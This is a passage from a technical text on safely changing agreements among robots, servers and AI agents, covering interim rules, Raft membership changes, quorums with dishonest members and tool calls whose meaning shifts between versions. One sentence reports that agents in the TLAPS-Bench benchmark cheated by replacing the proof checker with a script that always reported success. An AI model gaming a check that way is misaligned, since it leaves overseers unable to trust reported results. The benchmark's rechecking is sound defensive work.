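The table leaves out the pairing of old with new, which still causes a collision, so no robot may activate the new rule until every robot has left the old one. If nine of ten robots have adopted the interim rule and one of the nine moves on to the new rule early, it can still collide with the tenth. A robot has left the old rule only when it has adopted the interim rule and is clear of the junction, because a robot that entered just before adopting the interim rule may be inside for another four seconds.

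The operator can find out in two ways. In the first, each robot reports that it has adopted the interim rule and is clear. The operator doesn't need common knowledge, which acknowledgements do not create, because each robot follows the interim rule until it receives the new one, so its report remains true. A lost report only delays the change.

The other way is a lease. Suppose a robot may follow the old rule for 30 seconds after asking the operator for a renewal, and falls back to the interim rule if no renewal arrives. The robot counts from its request because a delayed reply could otherwise extend the lease. To change the rule, the operator stops granting renewals and waits. If a robot's clock runs 1% slow, its 30 seconds last 30.3 seconds, and a robot that enters the junction at the last moment needs 4 more to cross. After 34.3 seconds, no robot can be in the junction under the old rule,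 and the operator can send out the new rule.

The lease also prevents a robot that misses an order from continuing to drive under the old rule after the agreed time. But any radio failure longer than 30 seconds stops a robot at the junction, even when nobody is planning a change. A longer lease makes these stops rarer but slows every change.

The drawback of the interim rule is that once all the robots have adopted it, no robot crosses the junction until the first one activates the new rule. The junction stays safe throughout, but liveness depends on the operator completing the switch. If the operator's computer fails halfway, the robots are stuck until someone repairs it, like prepared agents whose coordinator has crashed.

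People have accepted this kind of pause too. Sweden moved its traffic from the left side of the road to the right at 05:00 on 3 September 1967. No position on the road suits both rules, so drivers who were out at the time had to stop, change sides and wait before driving on.

### Cheaper interim rules, and changes that have none

An interim rule restricts agents less when the old and new agreements have more in common. At the junction, the old and new rules never let the same robot go first, so a robot that follows both has to wait. In F1, servers in the interim states still do all their ordinary work and go without only the new index, which nobody depends on yet.

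Other changes allow two versions to run at once but restrict some operations in the meantime. Apache's upgrade instructions for Cassandra 5.1 forbid changes to the schema and cluster membership once the upgrade has started. The ban lasts until every node runs 5.1 and an operator has switched on a new service that manages this information. It does not cover ordinary reads and writes.

Coding agents can also keep working while they switch from locking whole files to locking single functions. Under an interim rule, an agent locks both the file and the function, and edits only that function. The file lock prevents conflicts with agents still using the old rule, and the function lock does the same for agents already using the new one. Agents on the interim rule still cannot edit the same file at the same time, so they don't benefit from the change yet, but none of them loses work.

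F1 uses this kind of double locking when it moves a column of data from one lock to another, and Rae and colleagues found that F1 could miss a conflicting change during the move. F1's locks record when someone last changed the data. Before a transaction saves its work, F1 checks whether that time has changed since the transaction read the data. A transaction can read while the old lock is in force and save when only the new one is. If someone else changed the data in the meantime under the old lock alone, the new lock shows no change and the check wrongly passes. To prevent this, F1 waits until every server uses both locks and then copies the later of the two times to the new one. A designer who checked each pair of neighbouring versions would miss this problem if they assumed that every transaction starts and ends under the same version.

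Some changes have no compatible intermediate step. Suppose exactly one of two pumps must run at all times, because a tank overflows if neither runs and empties if both do. The old agreement gives the job to pump A, and the new one gives it to pump B. If pump A switches to the new agreement first, neither pump runs, and if pump B switches first, both run. An interim rule that stops both pumps is no safer, because the tank would overflow.

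The designer then has to change the problem. A larger tank might withstand a few seconds with both pumps running, and accurate clocks can keep the overlap that short. The designer can also make the switch in smaller steps. If the pumps can run at part power and the tank tolerates a flow 10% too low, A can slow by a tenth, then B can speed up by a tenth, and so on. After 20 such steps, B is doing all the pumping, and the flow has never fallen below 90%.

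### The same message with a new meaning

To check whether two versions are compatible, a designer has to know what each one does with a message as well as what format it uses. In about a third of the incompatibilities between versions that Zhang and colleagues found, both versions could read the data but interpreted it differently.

One example comes from Kafka, a system that passes streams of messages between programs. An old client sent a request with the field for how long to keep a record set to "default". The newer server could read the request, but in the new version "default" implied that nobody would use the record's expiry time, so the server left that time empty. Another part of the server then tried to use it, and the system failed.

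A reused signal led to heavy losses at the trading firm Knight Capital. jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* quotes the regulator's account. In July 2012 the firm installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician failed to copy it to the eighth, which still had a function called Power Peg that was about ten years old. The new code used a flag that had once activated Power Peg, so the same flag had one meaning on seven servers and another on the eighth.

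The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that on 1 August Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. With a new flag, the eighth server would probably not have started the old function. An unknown signal can also cause a failure, but usually one that somebody notices.

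Zhang and colleagues recommend putting a version number in every stored record and every message that may pass between versions, so that the receiver can refuse what it might misread. A refusal works like a small interim rule, since the agents stop dealing with each other on that one matter. The version number protects them only if developers change it whenever the meaning of the data changes. In another Kafka case, developers changed a data format but not its version number.

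Language-model agents make this harder because much of what they rely on is prose, and an automatic comparison of formats does not detect a rewritten description. A tool call can even change meaning while it waits to run, a problem that *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) examines. F1's engineers could list every operation and prove what it does to the data, but nobody can do that for an agent that decides how to act on a paragraph of instructions, so its designers have to rely on tests.

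*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) gives an idea of how much such tests catch. It describes compatibility checks that run before a new component goes into use in a robot or other physical agent. In an experiment, the checks stopped 18 of 24 deliberately faulty versions and accepted all 18 harmless ones. The faults included altered interfaces, wider permissions and worse behaviour. In a longer trial, the full procedure kept every unsafe version out of use, but it also included a sandbox, a trial run alongside the old component, monitoring after activation and a way to restore the old component.

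## Changing who has the right to decide

In the transitions described so far, an operator or an engineering team decided on the new terms. Agents can also decide by voting, and a transition may then change who has a vote. Two-phase commit needs the consent of every agent, so one crashed machine can stop it. Many groups let a majority decide instead. When the membership of such a group changes, a majority of the old members and a majority of the new members can each reach a valid decision, and the two can conflict.

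### Why majorities have to overlap

A *quorum* is a set of members large enough to make a decision that binds the group. In most systems, any majority is a quorum. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, because each contains more than half of it. In a group of five, {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} share member 3. If members 1, 2 and 3 have approved a plan, member 3 knows about it and can refuse when 4 and 5 ask it to approve a conflicting one.

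Majorities of two different groups need not overlap. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 approve changes to a shared codebase, and the project adds agents 4 and 5 to the group. A majority of the old group is two votes, and a majority of the new group is three. News of the change reaches agents 3, 4 and 5 first. Agents 1 and 2, still counting three members, vote to rename a function. Agents 3, 4 and 5 vote to delete it. Each decision has a majority of the group as its voters know it, and no agent took part in both.

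### How Raft makes decisions

Most of what engineers know about changing a voting group safely comes from databases. Much of it concerns Raft, an algorithm that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014. Raft keeps the same list of decisions on several servers.

- The *log* is that list. Every server has a copy, though some copies may lag behind.
- The *leader* is the server that adds entries to the log and sends them to the others.
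- A *term* is a numbered period with at most one leader. A server that stops hearing from the leader raises the term number and asks for votes. Each server votes at most once per term, and a server that has seen a higher term refuses messages from a lower one.
- An entry is *committed* once the leader that wrote it has copied it to a majority. No later leader should ever overwrite it.

Elections protect committed entries because a server refuses to vote for a candidate whose log is less up to date than its own. A candidate's log is less up to date if its last entry comes from an earlier term, or if the last entries are from the same term and the candidate's log is shorter. A committed entry is on a majority of servers, and a candidate needs votes from a majority. These majorities overlap, so a candidate without the entry would need a vote from at least one server that has it, and that server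 would refuse.

The list of members is an entry in the log. A server uses a new list as soon as it receives the entry, before the entry is committed. During a change, servers therefore count votes using different lists.

### Joint consensus

Raft's original remedy, *joint consensus*, adds an intermediate stage. The leader first writes an entry that contains both the old and the new list. A server with this entry accepts a decision only if separate majorities of the old and new groups approve it. Once the joint entry is committed, the leader writes another entry with the new list alone. When that entry is committed, the departing servers can shut down.

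For the coding agents, a joint decision needs two votes from {1, 2, 3} and three from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. Agents 3, 4 and 5 can no longer delete the function by themselves, because only agent 3 belongs to the old group.

Like the interim rule at the junction, joint consensus is compatible with both the old and the new terms, even though those terms are incompatible with each other.

| One decision made by | Another made by | Do they share a member? |
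|---|---|---|
| Old group | Joint group | Yes, both need a majority of the old group |
| Joint group | Joint group | Yes |
| Joint group | New group | Yes, both need a majority of the new group |
| Old group | New group | Not always |

The leader prevents the last pairing by waiting for the joint entry to be committed. By then a majority of the old group has that entry and will not vote for any candidate without it, so the old group can no longer elect a leader alone. Unlike the robots, which all stop at the junction, the servers keep making decisions throughout, as long as a majority of each group is working. If agents 1 and 2 crash during the joint stage, the group has to wait for one of them to recover, even though 3, 4 and 5 form a majority of the new list.

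The last entry, which contains only the new list, lets administrators see when the old servers are no longer needed. Li (2025), in *Is "one-phase commit" Joint Consensus still correct?*, asked Raft's mailing list whether servers could skip this entry and switch to the new list once the joint entry was committed. A. Jesse Jiryu Davis replied that a leader might crash at that point, and its successor might have the joint entry without knowing whether it was committed. To be safe, the successor would have to seek a majority of the old group, but an administrator might already have shut those servers down, leaving the group safe but stuck.

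### Adding or removing one server at a time

In his 2014 dissertation, Ongaro proposed a simpler rule that does without the joint stage: change only one server at a time. A majority of n servers has at least ⌊n/2⌋ + 1 members, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. When a group grows from n to n + 1, the smallest old majority and the smallest new majority together have

(⌊n/2⌋ + 1) + (⌊(n + 1)/2⌋ + 1) = n + 2

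members. Only n + 1 servers exist, so at least one is in both. For a change from four servers to five, this gives 3 + 3 = 6 places for five servers. Removing a server works the same way, with n + 1 places for n servers. The leader may not start another change until the last one is committed, so the coding project would first grow to four agents and then to five.

A new server may have to vote before it has received the list that names it as a member. *Specifying and proving cluster membership for the Raft distributed consensus algorithm* (2015), a course paper by Brandon Amos and Huanchen Zhang, gives an example. A leader, S1, adds S4 to a group of three and sends the new membership list to S2, but S3 crashes before receiving it. If S1 then loses its leadership, both S1 and S2 count four members and need three votes to win an election. With S3 down, neither can win without S4, which has not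 yet received the new list. If S4 does not vote, the group has no leader. etcd, a widely used database built on Raft, had a bug of this kind in which servers on their way to becoming voters could not vote, so elections failed. *SysMoBench* (2025) reports that AI-written models of etcd's code reproduced the bug.

A server that has been removed from the cluster and lost its vote can also disrupt it. The server stops receiving messages from the leader, so it raises the term number and requests votes, which forces the current leader to step down. Raft therefore has servers ignore vote requests while they are still in contact with a leader.

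### Zhang's counterexample

While working on the course paper, Zhang found by hand a sequence of events in which servers following the one-at-a-time rule lose a committed decision. It starts with four servers, S1 to S4, that all have the list C = {S1, S2, S3, S4}. One leader tries to add S5 and another tries to remove S1.

1. S1 is the leader in term 1. To add S5, it writes the list D = {S1, S2, S3, S4, S5} and copies it to S5. S1 then goes offline. D is on two servers and needs three, so it is not committed.
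2. S2 has never received D. It starts term 2 and wins with the votes of S2, S3 and S4, which is three out of the four servers in C.
3. S2 removes S1 by writing the list E = {S2, S3, S4}, and copies it to S3. Two of the three servers in E now have it, so E is committed.
4. S1 comes back and stands for election in term 3. It still uses D, so it needs three votes out of five. It votes for itself, and S5 has the same log and agrees. S4 has received neither D nor E, so S1's log is longer than its own, and it also votes for S1.
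5. S1 is now the leader. It copies D to the other servers and overwrites E.

Raft has lost a decision it guaranteed to keep. Until S2 learns of term 3, it can also continue committing entries with S3 while S1 commits different ones with S4 and S5. Engineers call this *split brain*.

Each change involved only one server, as the rule requires. But D and E differ by two servers, S1 and S5, so they can have majorities with no member in common, such as {S1, S4, S5} in D and {S2, S3} in E. S2 was supposed to wait until any earlier change was committed, but it had no record of one.

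The failure requires a group with an even number of servers, two competing changes and a change of leader between them, as *A Graphical Interactive Debugger for Distributed Systems* (2018) explains. If the group starts with three servers, D has four members and needs three votes, while E has two members and needs both. The two majorities need five votes in total but there are only four servers, so they must share at least one server.

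The course paper also shows how easily a hand proof can miss such a case. Amos and Zhang try to prove that Raft never has two leaders in one term while its membership changes. In one step, they state that any majority of {1, …, n − 1} overlaps with any majority of {1, …, n + 1}, which is true for odd n but false for even n. With n = 4, {1, 2} is a majority of the first set and {3, 4, 5} is a majority of the second, but they have no members in common. The same situation occurs in the paper's own counterexample a few pages later.

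### Why a new leader has to commit an entry first

Zhang and Amos wrote to Ongaro in May 2015. He tried several solutions before he announced the bug and a fix on Raft's mailing list. The fix adds the condition that a leader must commit an entry from its own term before it writes a new member list. In practice, a newly elected leader writes a blank entry and waits for it to be committed.

In the counterexample, S2 wins term 2 and now has to commit a blank entry before it can remove S1. S2 still uses C, so it needs three of the four servers. S1 is offline, so those three must be S2, S3 and S4. When S1 returns, all three refuse to vote for it because its last entry is from term 1 and theirs are from term 2. S1 can get only two of the five votes, its own and S5's, so it cannot become leader.

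The same reasoning covers other cases. An unfinished change differs from the current list by one server, so each of its majorities overlaps with the majority that has the new leader's blank entry. The servers in the overlap refuse to vote for any candidate that has the unfinished change but not the blank entry, so no such candidate can win and commit the change. If the change had been committed before the election, the new leader would already have it, because too many voters would have refused a candidate without it.

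The fix requires one extra round of messages after an election and very little code. But rules this small are easy to leave out. Raft has a related rule that a leader may not treat an entry from an earlier term as committed just because a majority has a copy. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that this rule was missing from the framework's code, and that the first attempt to add it broke another property.

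### A voter that lost its memory

The joint rule avoids Zhang's bug because two competing joint decisions would each need a majority of the old group. The servers of the database RethinkDB used joint consensus to agree on which of them held each table, but the database still lost data when its membership changed.

Jepsen tests databases by disrupting their networks. For *RethinkDB 2.2.3 Reconfiguration* (2016), it repeatedly chose a random set of servers to hold a table while also cutting the network into random halves. In one run, a client wrote the value 0. Another client's later request to replace 3 with 0 should have failed because the value was no longer 3. It succeeded because two servers on opposite sides of the broken network were each accepting changes independently. Jepsen had found no such errors in earlier tests of RethinkDB with a fixed set of servers.

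RethinkDB's engineers traced this to the way servers left and rejoined. A server erased its data when it left a table and was supposed to receive a new identity if it came back. Messages about joining and leaving carried rising timestamps so that servers could ignore old ones. But to work around an earlier bug, the developers had let an inactive server accept any instruction to become active, whatever the instruction's timestamp. A delayed instruction could then bring a server back under its former identity without its data.

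A server that loses its memory and rejoins under the same name can vote twice in one term. For example, in a group of three, S3 might vote for S1 in term 5, forget that vote, rejoin and vote for S2. S1 and S2 would then each have two votes, counting their own, so both would become leader. The two majorities overlap in S3, but S3 has no record of its first vote, so it cannot prevent the conflict.

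Jepsen usually needed tens to hundreds of rounds of network cuts and membership changes to trigger the error, and thought it unlikely to affect many users. RethinkDB fixed it in versions 2.2.4 and 2.1.6. A voting agent based on a language model faces the same danger if an operator restarts it with an empty context. Ordinary software should record each agent's votes in permanent storage, and an agent that has lost its record should rejoin as a new member.

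### Proving a membership change safe

Ongaro had no formal proof for his fix when he announced it. The developers of MongoDB, another database, later adopted a version of the one-at-a-time approach, and researchers proved that version safe. MongoDB keeps the member list outside the log, which Davis says makes it easier to remove servers that have fallen behind. Each list has a version number and the term of the leader that wrote it, and a server replaces its list only with a newer one.

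Under the protocol in *Design and Analysis of a Logless Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol* (2021), a leader can change the member list only after checking that a majority of the current members have the current list, that a majority have reached the leader's term, and that the current group has committed everything that earlier groups committed. The check on terms serves the same purpose as Ongaro's blank entry, since servers that have reached the new term no longer follow an older leader. The new list must also meet the overlap condition, which requires every majority of the old group to share at least one server with every majority of the new group. *Extended membership change algo*, in the documentation of the Raft library Openraft, uses the same condition, which allows some changes of more than one server at a time.

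Schultz, Dardik and Tripakis (2021), in *Formal Verification of a Distributed Dynamic Reconfiguration Protocol*, gave a proof that a computer can check. They proved that every later leader has every committed entry, and that servers never commit two different entries at the same place in the log. To prove such a property P, they looked for a stronger statement I, called an *inductive invariant*, with three features:

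- I is true at the start.
- If I is true before any step of the protocol, it is true afterwards.
- Whenever I is true, P is true.

The invariant has 20 parts and the protocol has eight kinds of step, so the proof had to cover 8 × 20 = 160 separate claims. Two of the eight kinds of step are changing the member list and sending the new list to another server. The proof therefore covers the time when some servers have the new list and others still have the old one, for any number of servers and any order of events. Finding the invariant took one to two months, and the proof took about four more.

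The proof covers safety but not liveness, so it does not guarantee that a change ever finishes. It also applies only to an abstract description of the protocol, so the code that implements it can still contain mistakes. RethinkDB's bug was in the software that started and stopped servers, which a proof about voting alone would not have covered.

AI agents now do some of this work. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can prove 70 properties of real systems, and the best AI model proved 31. One of the accepted proofs shows that a model of etcd's version of Raft never has two leaders in the same term. Some agents tried to cheat, in one case by replacing the proof checker with a script that always reported success, so the benchmark rechecks every proof with untouched tools. Specula, a system of AI agents, deals with the gap between description and code by writing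 a description from the code and comparing it with recordings of the running program. It then searches for sequences of events that break the rules. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 249 bugs in 48 systems, with every bug reproduced in the actual code.

### When voters lie

Raft and MongoDB's protocol both assume that servers may crash but never lie. *T-RBFT* (2026) points out that a dishonest leader in Raft can send different entries to different servers. A dishonest voter can also vote twice, which RethinkDB's servers did by accident. *Agora* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to look for bugs in voting protocols, but leaves dishonest servers out of its tests of Raft and similar protocols. Such servers would easily break these protocols, though Liu and colleagues consider them unrealistic in actual deployments and think testing for them wastes computing power.

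Protocols that tolerate dishonest members need larger quorums. Suppose a group has n members, of which at most f are dishonest, and a decision needs q votes. The dishonest members may refuse to vote, so the honest ones must be able to reach a quorum alone, which means q ≤ n − f. Two quorums share at least 2q − n members, and at least one of those must be honest, so 2q − n ≥ f + 1. Together these give

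**n ≥ 3f + 1**.

To tolerate one liar, a group needs at least four members and a quorum of three. Three members are enough to tolerate one crash.

The same calculation applies to a change of membership. When a group grows from four to five, a majority of each is three, and the two majorities may share only one member. If that member is dishonest, it can support one decision in the old group and a conflicting one in the new group. Requiring a quorum of four in the new group prevents this, because any three of the old four and any four of the new five share at least two members, and only one of those can be dishonest.

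Members also need a way to prove who voted for what. *From Consensus to Chaos* (Afifi, Hegazy and Abousaif, 2026) shows that an attacker can forge or resend Raft messages, and proposes that servers authenticate each message and check that it is recent. Protocols that tolerate dishonest participants typically collect signed votes into a certificate. *Shipwright* (2025) reports that verification exposed a bug in its implementation, which accepted certificates with too few signatures. The bug could have let one malicious server convince an honest one of anything. In a group that changes, each signature should also name the member list it belongs to. Otherwise, former members could use their old keys to approve decisions after leaving.

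### When one party has many votes

These calculations don't help if one party can add copies of itself. Suppose a group has three honest agents and one dishonest one. The dishonest agent's owner proposes a new member, which is secretly a copy of the agent, and the honest agents approve it. The group now has two dishonest members out of five, more than a group of that size can tolerate. After two more additions, the owner has four votes out of seven and can decide everything by majority. Each addition involved only one member and satisfied the overlap condition.

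The group therefore needs a rule about who can become a voter, as well as rules about who may propose a change. It could verify who owns each agent and give each owner one vote. Bitcoin counts computing work instead of participants, so a miner gains nothing by pretending to be several miners.

Copies weaken a group even when no member is dishonest. The limit f on how many members fail at once is usually small because separate members seldom fail together. But copies of one language model with the same instructions may all misread a document in the same way, and copies on one machine all stop when it crashes. If three of a group's five voters are such copies, one shared misreading is enough to decide a vote, and one crash can prevent the group from reaching a majority.

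## Unfinished work and agents that missed the change

A group can approve new terms by a valid vote while its members are partway through jobs they began under the old ones. These jobs are *in-flight work*, the actions and obligations that agents have started but not finished when they activate the new agreement. Other agents may keep starting jobs under the old terms because they never heard about the change.

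Suppose a café's agent has ordered 18 crates of coffee, and before the delivery the supplier adopts an order form that counts in bags. The supplier can treat the open order in three ways:

- *Finish it under the old terms.* The supplier delivers 18 crates. Until then it has to keep software that can read the old form, and it must be able to tell old orders from new ones.
- *Cancel it.* The café orders again on the new form. This is safe only if nothing irreversible has happened, such as a truck leaving, and the café may have to consent because an accepted order is a promise.
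- *Convert it.* The supplier rewrites the order in bags. If a crate holds 12 bags, 18 crates become 216 bags. An order that is already half delivered also needs a record of how many crates have arrived.

### Draining and pinning

To *drain* an old version, an operator gives it no new work and retires it when its last job ends. The quiet period at the junction was a drain, because robots had to wait to enter until the last crossing finished. *Pinning* avoids that wait by tying each job to the version it started on, so later jobs can use the new terms immediately.

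Temporal makes software that keeps long, multi-step jobs running through crashes. Its *worker versioning* documentation describes two types of job that programmers can choose between. A pinned job runs to completion on one version of the code. An auto-upgrade job moves to new code as the operator rolls it out, so programmers must make sure the new code can continue from the job's recorded history.

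When an operator replaces a version that still has pinned jobs, the software marks it as "draining", then as "drained" once those jobs have all closed. According to Temporal's *Sunset and garbage collection*, the software counts open jobs only periodically, so a version may still be marked as draining shortly after its last job has ended. This delays the version's retirement, but marking it as drained too early could lead an operator to shut it down while it still has work.

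Pinning can make the mixed interval as long as the longest job. If coding tasks take up to three hours, pinning removes the three-hour pause, but old and new tasks run side by side for up to three hours. During that time, the agents still need either to follow an interim rule, such as locking both the file and the function, or to work on separate files.

Some jobs run for months or years, which is too long to keep an old version running. Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* recommends moving such a job to the new version when it ends one run and starts another. The new version then needs to handle only what the job carries over, not every state the job could have been in halfway through a step.

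If a pinned job is stuck on a faulty version, the operator can rewind it to a chosen point and assign it to another version. Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* describes a command that does both in one step. If these were separate steps, the job could resume on the faulty version in between. But rewinding a job's record doesn't recall an email or refund a payment, so someone has to check whether the job can safely repeat what it did after that point.

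### One configuration for each packet

Network engineers have applied pinning to jobs that last a fraction of a second. In *Abstractions for Network Update*, Reitblatt, Foster and colleagues (2012) studied networks in which a central controller gives each switch its rules for forwarding data packets. In their example, one entry switch sends traffic through three filters. The network must block remote logins from guests and unknown machines but allow them from students and faculty.

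At first, guests and unknown machines go through filter 1, which blocks logins. Students go through filter 2 and faculty through filter 3, both of which let everything pass. Filter 1 becomes overloaded, so the operator wants to send guests through filter 2, make filter 2 block logins, and move students to filter 3.

If the operator changes filter 2 first, the filter blocks students who are still using it. If the operator changes the entry switch first, guests' logins get through filter 2 unchecked. The operator can avoid both problems by moving the students, waiting until their last packets have cleared filter 2, turning on its blocking, and then moving the guests. But Reitblatt and colleagues point out that some changes, such as swapping the roles of filters 1 and 3, have no safe order.

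Their general solution is *per-packet consistency*: every packet is handled wholly by the old configuration or wholly by the new one. The controller achieves this with a *two-phase update*, which relies on a version number in each packet:

1. It installs the new rules on the interior switches, next to the old ones, and makes them apply only to packets marked version 2. No packet has that mark yet, so nothing changes.
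2. Once all the new rules are in place, it tells the entry switches, one by one, to mark incoming packets as version 2 instead of version 1.
3. When the last version 1 packet has left the network, it deletes the old rules.

The entry switches can change at different times because each packet enters through only one of them and keeps the mark it gets there. The mark also protects packets already halfway through the network, which changing every switch at the same instant would not do.

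The method also simplifies the proof that a change is safe, because an engineer who has checked the old and new configurations doesn't need to check any of the states in between. A packet's *trace* is the list of places it visits, with its contents at each place. Let Tr(C) be the set of traces that configuration C can produce, and let P be the set of traces that a safety rule allows. The old configuration C₁ and the new configuration C₂ obey the rule if Tr(C₁) ⊆ P and Tr(C₂) ⊆ P. During a per-packet consistent update, every trace belongs to Tr(C₁) ∪ Tr(C₂), apart from the version mark, so if both configurations obey the rule, every trace is also in P.

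Reitblatt and colleagues also proved the converse, that an update that preserves every rule of this type must be per-packet consistent. One such rule is that each trace must be one that C₁ or C₂ could have produced. Both configurations obey this rule, so the update must too.

The main drawback is that switches need space for both sets of rules during the update, which nearly doubles the number of rules on the most heavily loaded switch. Updating only the paths that change can take much less space. In one simulated network of 48 switches, where machines joined and left, this reduced the largest overhead from 92% to 20%.

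Step 3 is also harder than it looks. Sukapuram and Barua (2023), in *Enhanced Algorithms for Consistent Network Updates*, note that the two-phase update leaves open how to detect that the last old packet has left the network and how to recover if the update fails partway. Detection is easier in Temporal, which can count its open jobs, than in a network, where no signal is sent when a packet leaves.

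Some jobs consist of many packets. Suppose a network sends visitors whose addresses begin with 1 to server B, and then adds a server D for addresses beginning with 11. A visitor in the middle of a conversation with B could be sent to D, which has no record of that conversation, even though each packet followed one configuration. *Per-flow consistency* keeps the whole conversation on one configuration. The controller can let each old rule expire once no traffic has used it for a while. But if many conversations share a rule, one may always be in progress, which would keep the rule from expiring.

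Per-packet consistency doesn't cover relations between packets, such as the order in which they arrive. The two robots have a similar problem. If the operator marks each trip with the rule in force when it began and both robots follow their marks, each trip follows one rule throughout. But a northbound robot whose trip began under the old rule still collides with an eastbound robot whose trip began under the new one. Pinning a job to its starting terms protects it from a change in those terms, but doesn't make it safe alongside jobs on different terms.

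### Converting work in progress

The controller that manages a network also needs upgrades, and its unfinished work includes the information it has gathered from earlier traffic. *HotSwap*, by Vanbever, Reich and colleagues, describes a firewall that lets outside machines reply to inside ones but blocks outside machines that make contact first. If an inside machine sends a message and the operator restarts the controller before the reply arrives, the new controller has no record of the message and blocks the legitimate reply.

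Losing the record can also make a firewall too permissive. Suppose it permanently blocks any outside machine that has made three uninvited attempts to connect. After a restart, an inside machine sends a message to one of the blocked machines. The new controller has a record of only this message, so it allows the two machines to communicate.

HotSwap converts the old controller's state by replaying past events to the new controller while the old one still runs the network. It collects the new controller's instructions without sending them to the switches, compares the resulting rules with those already in place, and then applies the differences with a consistent update. In tests on a simulated network, an ordinary restart caused about 15 seconds of disruption and lost up to 90% of traffic. The team saw no disruption with HotSwap.

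Storing every event forever is impractical, so operators keep a shorter history. Vanbever and colleagues require that, whatever events come next, the new controller's output after the shorter history and those events is an acceptable substitute for its output after the full history and the same events. A controller that only tracks where each machine is can keep just the latest event for each one, but the firewall has to keep its count of uninvited attempts. Conversion therefore requires knowing which parts of the past the new terms depend on, and it fails if nobody recorded those parts.

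### Tool calls that change meaning while they wait

For an agent based on a language model, unfinished work can be as small as one tool call. The agent reads the tool's description and writes a call, which may then wait for a person's approval or for a broken connection to recover. During the wait, an operator can replace the program that will carry out the call. A standard call contains only the tool's name and the agent's arguments, so it doesn't identify the version of the tool whose description the agent read.

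*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* uses the term *schema-epoch drift* for a failure in which an agent forms a call under one version of a tool, but another version carries it out and gives the same words a different effect. The main example is GitHub's own tool server, which lets agents create repositories, the folders that hold a project's code. If a call gives a name but omits the "private" field, version 1.3 creates a public repository, while version 1.4 creates a private one.

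An agent that has read version 1.4's description can therefore correctly leave the field out. If the operator goes back to version 1.3 while the call awaits approval, the call publishes the code once approved. The researchers confirmed both effects using unmodified releases and a local recorder in place of GitHub's live service. Similarly, in Microsoft's tool server for its Azure cloud, omitting a field left a new resource open to the public network under the older version but not under the newer one.

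Comparing the descriptions would catch these two cases but not all of them. For example, the relevant description was the same in two releases of a tool for the version-control program Git. The older release treated a dangerous argument as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the argument.

To test the whole path from model to tool, the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol an invented tool with a default recipient. The model wrote a call with no arguments, which under the tool's first version meant a safe recipient. While the call waited for permission, the researchers released a second version that changed the default to a protected recipient, with a notice that the list of tools had changed. The software left the waiting call unchanged, and all 12 calls held this way, across four patterns of update, went to the protected recipient. In six comparison runs with a stable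 or compatible tool, the calls went to the safe recipient, and in two more a strict check stopped them. The test shows that ordinary software allows this failure, but not how often it happens in practice, because the researchers timed every update to fall within the wait.

A rolling update produced the same failure with GitHub's real releases. The model formed a call from version 1.4's description, which an intermediate catalogue had stored. The operator's standard tool then replaced all four running copies of the server with version 1.3. Every call held during that change requested a public repository, while calls made without a change requested a private one. The server's network address stayed the same throughout, so the agent could not use it to tell which version would answer.

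Agents can avoid the GitHub reversal by writing "private: true" explicitly, since both versions interpret that the same way. But they would need to do this for every default that might change. In another test, a prompt led the model to use safe, explicit arguments, but 9 of the 16 completed calls still reached a different version from the one described to the model.

### Which versions may carry out a waiting call

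The proposed remedy, *formation-consistent dispatch*, keeps a record of each call from the moment the agent forms it. The record names the exact version the agent saw and at most one successor that may replace it. If A(t) is the set of versions permitted to carry out the call at time t, and A₀ is the set when the agent formed it, then for any later time t₂ ≥ t₁:

A(t₂) ⊆ A(t₁) ⊆ A₀

An operator may withdraw a version from the set for safety reasons but can't add one, even if a reviewer later certifies that the new version is harmless. Adding it would extend an approval to software the approver never considered. The agent has to form a new call instead, and get new approval if the organisation requires it. An organisation could approve any future version that stays within stated limits, but that would give its operators more authority.

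The system accepts a successor to A₀ only if everything the successor might do with that call is within what was approved. For a call that allows a private repository named "project-x", version 1.3 passes if the call includes "private: true" and fails if the call omits that field.

The successor may act only once the original version has no work in progress, because the original may still be carrying out a call even when it is unreachable. In all 20 trials, a simpler system that switched as soon as the connection disappeared ran the successor while the original was still working, whereas formation-consistent dispatch always refused to. If a connection breaks and nobody knows whether a call took effect, formation-consistent dispatch doesn't repeat the call or pass it on until someone has settled the question.

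The researchers compared four policies on six waiting calls. All six had been approved under version 1.4, which was then retired, leaving only version 1.3. Three calls included "private: true", and the other three left the field out.

| Policy | Calls with "private: true" | Calls without the field | Calls needing new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin to the exact version | None run | None run | 6 |
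| Deny the whole release | None run | None run | 6 |
| Approve the whole release | All 3 run, private | All 3 run, public | 0 |
| Formation-consistent dispatch | All 3 run, private | None run | 3 |

Pinning performs badly here because the operator retired version 1.4 before the pinned calls had finished. If the operator had let them finish first, all six calls would have run as intended. The new method is useful when an operator has to retire an old version early, for example because it has a security flaw. The six calls are two calls repeated three times, so they illustrate the policies' logic but are weak evidence of how much work each policy would save in a real organisation.

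The check on a successor relies on human experts, who describe what a part of a tool's code can do and which inputs the description covers. If they miss an effect, the system can approve an unsafe version. An operator must also list every setting that can change the tool's behaviour. With four expert descriptions, the software analysed 29 of 32 official releases automatically and referred the other three to a person. The extra checks took less than a millisecond on one machine and added about 10 milliseconds to a typical call on a replicated system. Under heavy load, the replicated system handled about 63% as many requests as it did without the checks.

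### Fencing tokens

Even a careful record of waiting calls doesn't stop an agent from acting when it has lost its authority and doesn't know it. A lease is supposed to stop the agent once it expires, but Kleppmann (2016) explains why the agent's own check of the lease is unreliable. A program may freeze for minutes while the computer reorganises its memory. If it freezes between checking its lease and writing, the lease may have expired by the time it resumes and writes. A message sent before the lease expires can also arrive afterwards. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

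A *fencing token* moves the check to the resource that the agents want to change. The service that grants permission attaches a number to each grant, and every number is higher than the last. Suppose two agents update a warehouse's record of its coffee, which starts at 40 crates:

1. Agent A gets permission with token 33. It reads "40", intends to subtract 5 and freezes.
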